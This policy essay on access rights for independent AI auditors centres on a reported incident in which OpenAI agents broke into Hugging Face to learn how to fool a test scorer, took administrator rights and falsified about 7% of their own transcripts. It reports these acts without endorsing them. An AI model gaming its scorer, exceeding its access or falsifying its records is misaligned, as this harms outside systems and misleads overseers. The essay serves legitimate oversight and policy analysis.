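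The model also made more ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and making up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. That is probably right, and it makes the shortage of time a more serious problem. The AI analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and the team had no time to read and use much of the full-set results from three of the twelve searches. A model from another source could have provided a second analysis for comparison. If its weights were freely available, it could have run on OpenAI's servers without exposing the transcripts to a competitor, though its analysis might have been worse.

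### How the fuller records changed the findings

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They asked for data, and OpenAI staff found it and handed it over. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, many of whom they found forthcoming. The timeline METR published shows how much the investigators' conclusions depended on which transcripts they had.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
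|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more on request | Nothing with confidence; the full message board arrived late on the last day |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | The main kinds of message and how the agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in all | The order of events in the agents' large joint projects, and the fact that agents had falsified some of their own records |

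OpenAI's staff had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can help reconstruct an attack, but they are a poor guide to how common any behaviour was. On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but said they were happy to continue with what they had if they could describe its limitations. OpenAI chose to have them continue with the existing data, saying it would need substantial extra time to put the broader data together.

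The gap was large. The investigators took 15 messages about the attack from the board and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. They wrote in their second draft that they could be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back to work on a fuller set of transcripts.

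That set contained 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time OpenAI searched for every transcript from that week's test that mentioned the main message board, a simple method similar to one the investigators had proposed. After checking the result, METR concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators would have had to publish a report without confident conclusions. A report after the second visit would have been much better but still wrong in places. Until the third visit, the team thought a label that kept appearing on the board was a stage of some project. It was an agent's name, and it usually referred to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. The team also had not yet discovered that some agents had successfully falsified their transcripts, which an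 earlier search for deception had missed.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries the agents had falsified. The falsifications the team found were small and obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. Subtler falsification would be harder to detect, and METR does not rule out having missed some.

Other defects in the records had more ordinary causes. Each transcript gave an approximate start and end time, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had checked the clock, and OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so that the investigators could test their method. Some activity was missing because the machines running the agents had reset. The copy of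 the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on July 20 and agents had gained administrator rights over computers that ran the repository by July 19. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board, but cannot rule it out.

### What OpenAI could remove from the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. The investigators wrote part of the first draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent it to their own accounts the next day. OpenAI then returned comments or redactions four times between August 2 and August 24. The report came out on August 26, at the same time as OpenAI's own account, which the investigators had not seen.

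The biggest visible loss was the agents' verbatim reasoning. The private version of the report contained more than 100 raw excerpts, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report notes. Most published evaluations offer less assurance than this, although readers have to trust the investigators' view of what was important.

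OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR says it was "consciously aware" that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this concern affected its judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It also says it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

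METR had earlier made a similar admission in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies. METR said it had tried not to invite striking comparisons between them, but that it stood by its conclusions. Outsiders have since negotiated firmer publication rights. According to the commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's November agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

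### The critics and METR's defence

Most critics objected more to OpenAI's control of the investigation than to its findings. The Indian Express called the report the most comprehensive account so far but stressed that OpenAI had dictated the terms and that the full story might still be untold. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole two months of misbehaviour, but in less depth, and the investigators had no mandate to check it.

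Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI objected that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent. Their *Guardian* article, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), calls for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. It could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts like METR. Its investigations would require clear triggers and be limited to the incident, and the law would protect certain confidential information.

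In November, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the investigation "not exactly a complete study", citing the six days on site and the heavy use of AI analysis. A harsher critic could argue that METR should have declined the work, because OpenAI got credit for admitting independent investigators while keeping the power to limit what they examined.

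METR says the exercise sets an "excellent precedent". It credits OpenAI with providing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and unusually high rate limits, and with making staff available during a busy period. It is also grateful that OpenAI brought in outsiders while the company's own investigation was still under way.

METR's praise is not strong evidence by itself, because METR admits that it wants to be invited back. The contents of the report are better evidence. OpenAI had first said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They also published the scale of the agents' collaboration and the falsified transcripts, which were probably unwelcome findings for OpenAI. The critics could cite so many weaknesses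 partly because the investigators had listed them.

The report therefore seems a fairly reliable guide to what the agents did during that week, but a poor one to how OpenAI behaved, which was outside its scope. If METR had refused these terms, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account of both.

### What a legal right would have changed

A right of access would have helped most with getting the investigators in and widening what they could examine. If section 5 of the FRONTIER Act had already applied to OpenAI, and the investigators had been working for its licensed IVO, they would not have needed an invitation. They could have asked about the safeguards, the weeks before June 26 and the days after July 13. To refuse, OpenAI would have had to argue that the answers were not reasonably necessary to assess its safety measures. The Commerce Department would have received the unredacted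 report, including all the raw excerpts. Illinois's yearly audit would have been less useful, because the state's Act does not provide for an investigation after an incident.

A legal right of access would also have eased METR's worry about discouraging future invitations, but an assessor that wants to keep its client may still be careful about its tone.

A right to investigate an incident is of little use if nobody outside the company knows about it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). California's law did not require OpenAI to report it (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might not have known there was anything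 to investigate. The federal bill's 72-hour reporting rule would matter here at least as much as its access provision.

The shortage of time would have been harder to fix, because "timely" access can still be brief. A right to records would not have guaranteed the fuller set of transcripts either, because OpenAI's staff would still have run the searches and could have believed in good faith that the first 285 were enough. OpenAI provided the rest after the investigators showed how much was missing and noted it in a draft. The company may simply have wanted a better report, but the prospect of a published report with a large gap probably helped. Section 5's rule that an IVO must report material limitations would let every assessor apply the same pressure.

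Parity, a common remedy for unequal access, would not have helped with the locked model. It requires a company to give outsiders access as good as its own, and OpenAI's researchers were locked out too. A regulator could instead order the company to reactivate the model under tight controls, but somebody would then have to judge whether the experiments were worth the risk of running it again. It is not obvious that an auditor with only a general right of access to "systems" should make that decision.

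A right of access could not have supplied the missing timestamps if OpenAI's systems had not recorded them in a usable form. Even complete logs might not be accurate. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. But even an honest attestation could not ensure that the transcripts were accurate, because the agents themselves had falsified some of them.

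## Choosing the auditor and fixing the scope

OpenAI chose the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack and agreed on seven questions with them before they had read any transcripts. Every audit requires somebody to choose the auditor, pay for the work, approve the individuals who will do it and write the questions. A developer that makes all of these decisions can get a favourable report without withholding any documents, because it can hire a lenient auditor or ask only about things that went well.

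### Who chooses and who pays

Illinois lets the developer choose its own auditor, which has practical advantages. The developer knows what skills the work requires, can start quickly, and can turn away a firm it doesn't trust with its secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for evaluators, including knowing how tests of advanced models go wrong, holding no equity in the company, and not depending on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides which evaluators meet them.

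A company may shop for the auditor most likely to approve of it, and auditors who want next year's contract will know this. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent shopping, as well as waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

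A government can narrow the choice by licensing auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Licensing keeps out unqualified firms and lets the regulator revoke a dishonest firm's license. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that proposed IVOs in 2025 and helped draft the bill. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their work. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill that creates a framework for IVOs and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. But a developer that can choose among several licensed firms can still choose the most lenient, which gives the others a reason to relax their own standards.

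If a regulator assigns the auditor, audit firms no longer compete to please the developer. The European Commission can already appoint experts to evaluate a model under the AI Act. But the regulator has to know the field well enough to choose, and it might send someone with ties to a competitor. A developer should therefore be able to object to an appointment on stated grounds, with the regulator ruling on the objection.

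Who pays the auditor is a separate decision from who chooses it. A regulator could assign the auditor and still bill the developer, which would do little harm if the developer could not negotiate or withhold the fee. Alternatively, all developers could pay into a common fund that hires auditors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that when Anthropic announced it would pay Accenture to evaluate it, the company said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

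Auditors can also be funded by donations. METR relies on donors, so it doesn't risk losing a fee, but it could still lose access to the models it studies.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these choices comes from audits of factory pollution in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit, in which an outside firm measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

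The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system, assigned auditors to those plants at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could no longer hire a friendly auditor or refuse to pay an unfriendly one. Independent technical staff then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of plants to check the auditors' figures. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were accurate. The other 240 plants kept the old system, and the researchers arranged repeat measurements at some of them for comparison.

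Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). According to the repeat measurements, the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so lack of skill cannot explain the difference. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on a measure that combined several pollutants. The largest reductions came from the heaviest polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

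The researchers tested random assignment, central payment and repeat checks as a package, so the results don't show how much each contributed. A legislature that adopted only central payment, for example, could not count on the 80%.

### Applying it where auditors are scarce

The finding about auditors who worked under both systems probably applies to AI too, because it concerns incentives rather than pollution. A firm that knows its client can replace it may not report honestly, even if it is licensed and technically skilled.

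Repeat checks are also promising. If an inspector rechecks a random 20% of an auditor's results, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has about an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8 to the power of 10). Repeat checks might be more exact for AI models than for factories, because a developer can keep a copy of the model that the auditor tested, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But many of an AI auditor's most important findings are judgments, such as whether senior staff took a warning seriously, and an inspector who disagreed with such a judgment would not have shown that the auditor lied.

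Random assignment is much harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and an established market of firms that could take the same standard measurements. Freedman told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, and they are not interchangeable. If a regulator had licensed eight auditors, but three lacked the biology skills for a particular audit and three others did business with the developer or a rival, it could choose at random between only two.

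These two may also know the developer's staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

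Third-party AI evaluators are growing quickly. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026. But METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, and even with more money, it takes time to find or train people who can investigate a large training run.

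A regulator could work around some of the shortage by assigning only the lead auditor and letting it hire specialists for the rest. Brundage and colleagues also see a role for this arrangement. Central payment doesn't require a large pool of auditors, so it is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat system to adopt now.

The effect on pollution is the least certain to carry over to AI audits. Gujarat's plants had a regulator that could act on an honest report. Such a report might embarrass an AI developer, but in most places no one could yet order the developer to change a model in response to the findings.

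### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, a national regulator rather than the company decides which researchers qualify for access to data. Article 40 of the Act gives those researchers a right to data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, is normally the one in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters.

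Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and show that they can protect the data. They must also explain why they need the data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, or the platform's measures against those risks. If the coordinator accepts the application, it gives the researcher "vetted" status for that project and sends the platform a request for the data.

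The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it does not have the data or if providing access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest another way to provide the data or something equivalent, and the coordinator decides. Neither ground gives the platform a veto over the researcher.

This route has a short record because it opened only on October 29, 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. There has been more enforcement under a different part of Article 40, which lets researchers apply for access to public data, such as posts and view counts, without a coordinator's approval. In practice, the platforms have run the application process and judged whether applicants meet the legal criteria.

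Researchers have had trouble getting public data from platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made the process too burdensome. On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data on their own, and the Commission found that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

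The X decision supports taking the choice of researchers away from the company, though it does not show that the vetted route works better. A coordinator can be slow or too cautious, and nobody has yet used the route long enough to compare it with company-controlled access. An AI law could still borrow the route's limited grounds for objection, which let a developer raise legitimate concerns about secrets but not reject a researcher for being critical.

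### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

AI companies choose the auditor themselves in the most ambitious voluntary programmes so far. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Six days later Anthropic chose Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) cites Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as one reason for the choice. Faculty would test models and their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, more than any nonprofit evaluator could match.

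Critics soon pointed to the companies' other business together. In December 2025 they had formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's model, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture therefore makes money by promoting the product that Faculty evaluates. NPR found that neither company's press release on the evaluation work addressed the potential conflict. Hiring Accenture would raise a similar problem at OpenAI. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Accenture announced a partnership a few days before the Anthropic deal.

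Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter setting out conditions for this work, including that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture, which owns Faculty, would not meet that condition. Faculty's staff may well do honest work, but a damaging report on Claude could cost Accenture sales, and outsiders could not tell whether that risk had affected the report. The Digital Services Act addresses a similar conflict in the yearly audits that platforms commission. It bars any firm that has, in the previous 12 months, sold the platform other services connected with the matters under audit.

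METR's role at Anthropic is easier to defend. The Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangement announced on October 15. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can report its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions.

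Anthropic reserves this treatment for the highest of three tiers. An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. SecureBio started in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Expanding access as trust grows is reasonable, but an evaluator that hopes for more access has a reason to be agreeable.

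Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic explains in its October update that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who work for several developers, as METR does, are a particular concern because they could accidentally pass one company's secrets to another. This is a good reason to control information, and perhaps to screen individuals for conflicts of interest, but a weaker reason to let the developer choose the organisation, since a regulator could appoint one and require the same confidentiality.

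Anthropic's leaders compare the company's arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the bank, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But a government agency sends examiners to a bank, whereas Anthropic invited METR and no law would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

### OpenAI's November agreements

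On November 16 OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with four outside groups. The table covers these agreements and the arrangements at Anthropic. The details of OpenAI's agreements come mainly from passages that thezvi quotes, from Mother Jones and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Developer and outside group | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
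| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic: Accenture's Faculty | Models, safeguards and whether models behave as intended | At an early stage in October, with less access than METR |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Lowest tier of access |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
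| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can interview |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |

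Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within the reinforcement learning run it examines. METR and OpenAI had also tentatively agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not on its scope.

Transluce's published terms show how a developer can control who joins an audit team. OpenAI must approve each person who will work on site, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are legitimate, since an unsuitable person could leak a model or have a stake in a competitor. Under the agreement, Transluce can appeal a dispute over access or other conditions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may be more independent than the managers, but it is still part of OpenAI's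 governance.

Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics accused OpenAI of retreating from Altman's September pledge. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story reposted by Head Topics, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team but is not on the approved list.

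OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It deserves some credit for making these agreements when no law required them. Still, an employee with a complaint may not want OpenAI to know they have contacted an assessor.

In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make staff more reluctant to talk to assessors.

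### Writing the questions

thezvi makes a more basic criticism of the OpenAI pilots, which is that none of the four checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI has invited evaluators, in other words, but no auditor. Better access would not fix this, because an assessor with a full employee account still has to answer the question in the contract.

One approach is to keep the audit open-ended. OpenAI has described its earlier external testing this way, with outside teams using their own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular capability. This can produce unexpected findings, but the evaluator may spend a few weeks exploring a large company without reaching a firm conclusion.

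Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI covers four such claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This claim is useful because a single clear counterexample would disprove it. But a developer can choose to offer only the claims it is confident in. All four claims in the OpenAI assessment concern subversion, for example, so they would not cover a harmful act that a model carried out openly on the company's instructions.

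A law could reduce this problem by setting a minimum list of questions and letting the auditor add to it. The developer could propose changes for reasons of security or cost, but the auditor would decide, subject to appeal to the regulator. Developers would probably object that auditors might add questions endlessly. A fixed budget would limit the additions without letting the developer control what the audit covers.

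Narrow scopes are often sensible, particularly for a first pilot or a small team. METR's study of Claude Opus 5.5 looked at whether the model could accelerate AI research, and METR clearly stated that its summary did not assess alignment, as Tom's Guide notes. No reader should mistake that for a cover-up. Certain patterns should, however, make a regulator or reader suspect that a developer has narrowed the scope to avoid a finding:

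- The scope excludes the subject of a recent incident or complaint. An audit after the Hugging Face attack that ignored how OpenAI supervised its agents would be an example.
- The period under review begins after the first known problem or ends before the last one. OpenAI's choice of June 26 to July 13 did both, although it had a plausible reason.
- The assessor can examine only the final version of a model, when the concern is about training or internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final-version tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.
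- The assessor proposed a broader study than the one in the contract, and nobody has explained the difference. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was less expansive than METR's own proposal, which is at least candid.
- The developer chooses the interviewees and leaves out the people who ran the test or raised the concern.
- The developer rejects a team member without giving a reason, or replaces an auditor soon after a critical report.
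- The developer grants routine requests for more material but starts to refuse them once the assessor has found something.

The last of these is the most informative, because a shortage of time or staff would normally affect harmless requests as well. Outsiders can spot it only if they know what the assessor asked for and when. Transluce plans to publish its requests for further access, OpenAI's answers, and how they affected its conclusions. A law could require every auditor to do the same and to attach its original proposal to the final report.

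## Waiting times and deadlines

An auditor with a legal right of access, qualified staff and good questions may still learn little if the developer takes too long to answer. Delay is harder to describe in a report than refusal, because the developer can agree to every request, blame a busy week or a broken server (often truthfully), and deliver the material too late for the auditor to use.

Illinois sets no time limit for access, and the FRONTIER Act requires only that it be "timely". American telephone regulators faced similarly vague wording in the 1990s. They found ways to measure delay, but the conduct of the companies they regulated showed that such measurements can miss delays.

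### How long outside testers get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators have made public. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so there may be small errors, but most entries quote an evaluator's report or a system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model.

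| Model and release | Outside tester | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
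| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

The EU Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, though this is a guideline, not an entitlement. None of the periods in the table is that long. METR came closest with GPT-5. OpenAI gave it a first version of the model four weeks before release, but it is unclear whether METR kept its access until release. SecureBio had four days with Astra later in 2026, half as long as it had with GPT-5.5.

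These figures may not be typical, since many developers report outside testing without disclosing how long it lasted, but testers' complaints are consistent with them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks. Researchers also often share a single rate-limited connection to the model with other testers, so a week of access may allow much less than a week of work. OpenAI's embedded assessments are longer, but they are pilots.

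The length of a finished test can be ambiguous. OpenAI reported that METR tested its o3 and o4-mini models for 15 days in 2025, while METR said three weeks. Both are right if OpenAI counted working days. A law that set a period of "15 days" without specifying calendar or working days would invite the same confusion.

An auditor can be given access to a model but too little time to assess it, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received a first version of the model on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, so it decided not to give a formal assessment, and the public got no finding from Apollo on whether the model was safe to release.

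### Why a fixed launch date shortens the test

If the developer has fixed the launch date, auditors who start late have less time to test the model.

Suppose a developer promises an evaluator access 20 business days before launch. The evaluator needs two days to get its software working with the model, and three at the end to write up its findings and let the developer respond. That leaves 15 days for testing. The developer then takes five days to issue the accounts, and a fault in the interface takes up another three. Only seven days of testing remain, less than half of what the evaluator planned, although the developer can fairly call the eight lost days a minor technical delay. If the most important experiment takes ten days, the evaluator has to drop it.

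When time is short, evaluators lose their most informative work first. Charnock and colleagues explain that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build special software for the model or repeat failed runs. They can still use public benchmarks and standard attacks, but these tend to find only the obvious problems. Halving the testing time may therefore reduce what evaluators learn about an unfamiliar danger by much more than half.

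Developers have reasonable objections to longer tests. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests may delay a release, and that the model may change so much in 20 business days that the version tested is too different from the product. Letting the evaluator prepare on an early version and then repeat its most important tests on the final one would partly solve the second problem. METR began its GPT-5 evaluation with an early version on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI had six days to act on them before it released the model on August 7.

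A law could protect testing time by counting only the days on which access worked and delaying the model's release until the evaluator had received the agreed number of days. Developers would worry that a slow evaluator could then hold up a product for months. To prevent that, the law could fix the number of days in advance and not extend the test for delays the evaluator caused.

The yearly compliance audit in Illinois does not have to finish before a launch date, but delay can still reduce what the auditor examines. An auditor working for a fixed fee has to pay its staff while they wait for records, and after a few weeks it may decide that a smaller sample is enough.

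### The New York telephone orders

The best-documented case of delay under an access right comes from the American telephone industry. Until 1996, one company usually had the exclusive right to provide local telephone service in an area. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required these companies to share their networks with new competitors, which could lease individual parts to serve their own customers. The lease terms had to be "just, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004).

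The Act also offered an incentive. The regional companies that came out of the old Bell telephone monopoly could not sell long-distance service in their own states until they met a 14-item checklist, which included fair access to their networks. Bell Atlantic, the local company in New York and later part of Verizon, wanted to sell long-distance service in the state.

Bell Atlantic's competitors depended on its ordering systems as well as its wires. When a competitor won a customer, it sent an electronic order to Bell Atlantic, which was supposed to acknowledge the order, confirm or reject it, and send one notice when it had finished the work and another when it had updated its billing records. After the second notice, the competitor knew it could start billing without the customer also getting a bill from Bell Atlantic. If an order disappeared, the competitor still had a legal right to the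 line, but its customer was annoyed and had no service.

New York's regulator, the Public Service Commission, knew of this risk and arranged an independent test. The accounting firm KPMG posed as a competitor, and Hewlett-Packard built the software connecting it to Bell Atlantic. Bell Atlantic said in a press release that KPMG had examined more than 900 performance criteria over a year and raised only 49 exceptions. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had to approve the company's entry into long distance, reported in *Application by Bell Atlantic New York for Authorization Under Section 271* (1999) that the test had found numerous shortcomings, which Bell Atlantic corrected before KPMG tested again. In its final report, in August 1999, KPMG concluded that the systems could handle the volume of orders one could reasonably expect.

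KPMG found that Bell Atlantic was late in telling competitors about changes to its systems. The company had agreed to send final documentation 45 days before most changes, so that competitors could adapt their software. From January to June 1999, it met that deadline for three of the 19 changes it had initiated, and KPMG marked the item "Not Satisfied". From August to October, it met the deadline for eight of ten, which the FCC considered good enough.

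Bell Atlantic could give notice of emergency changes at any time before making them. AT&T and Sprint complained that it was labelling ordinary changes as emergencies to avoid the longer notice period. The FCC was not persuaded, noting that the companies had since worked out a narrower definition of an emergency and that the number of emergency changes had fallen from 26 in July to ten in August, 12 in September and six in the first half of October. The FCC may have been right, although its figures show no further fall after August. The complaint is still a useful warning to anyone drafting a deadline, because a company that decides what counts as an exception can change its own obligations.

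The Department of Justice (1999) advised the FCC in November that Bell Atlantic had not shown its ordering systems to be "stable and predictable". The FCC still approved the company's application to sell long-distance service in New York in December, the first such approval in the country, and sales began on January 5, 2000.

By then Bell Atlantic's competitors were already losing track of their orders. A competitor that didn't receive a notice could file a trouble ticket listing the affected orders. The table shows the numbers Bell Atlantic reported, taken from the FCC's *Bell Atlantic-New York Authorization Under Section 271 of the Communications Act* (2000), with a daily average for comparison.

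| Period | Orders listed in trouble tickets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | 33,000 | 1,100 |
| December 1999 | 60,000 | 1,900 |
| January 2000 | More than 86,000 | 2,800 |
| February 1–11 | 48,000 | 4,400 |
| February 12–19 | 28,133 | 3,500 |
| February 20–23 | 18,454 | 4,600 |

Bell Atlantic had trouble finding some orders and had to ask competitors to submit them again. In other cases it had the order but failed to send the notices on time. However, a trouble ticket isn't proof that the company lost an order, and competitors may have been sending more orders each month.

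Nobody proved that Bell Atlantic did this deliberately. In a statement on March 7, Bell Atlantic (2000) blamed software problems that it said it had already resolved. Competitors suffered regardless of the cause. Channel Futures' *Bell Atlantic's OSS Problems Spill Out of N.Y* quotes AT&T's chairman, C. Michael Armstrong, saying that each late order damaged AT&T's brand. Bell Atlantic declined his request to stop selling long-distance service until it had fixed the problem.

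This happened within months of a thorough test. KPMG may have missed the problems because it tested the system before the orders of early 2000 arrived, or because a single pretend competitor could not find everything. MCI WorldCom, a real competitor, later said that testing alongside KPMG had uncovered important problems that KPMG's own test would have missed. MCI WorldCom had an interest in saying this, because it was asking to take part in another test at the time, but the claim is plausible. A regulator that certifies an AI developer's access process once, with a friendly trial audit, could make the same mistake.

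### How the regulators restored the service

The FCC opened an investigation on February 7, 2000, and settled it on March 9. Bell Atlantic admitted no violation but agreed to pay $3 million to the US Treasury. In a separate statement that day, Bell Atlantic (2000) said it would also credit its wholesale customers $10 million as part of its agreement with federal and state regulators.

The settlement required Bell Atlantic to report each week how much it had done within three business days: the share of missing-notice complaints it had cleared, the share of new orders it had confirmed or rejected, and the share of completed orders for which it had sent a billing notice. A company officer had to swear to the figures, and Bell Atlantic had to publish them on its website.

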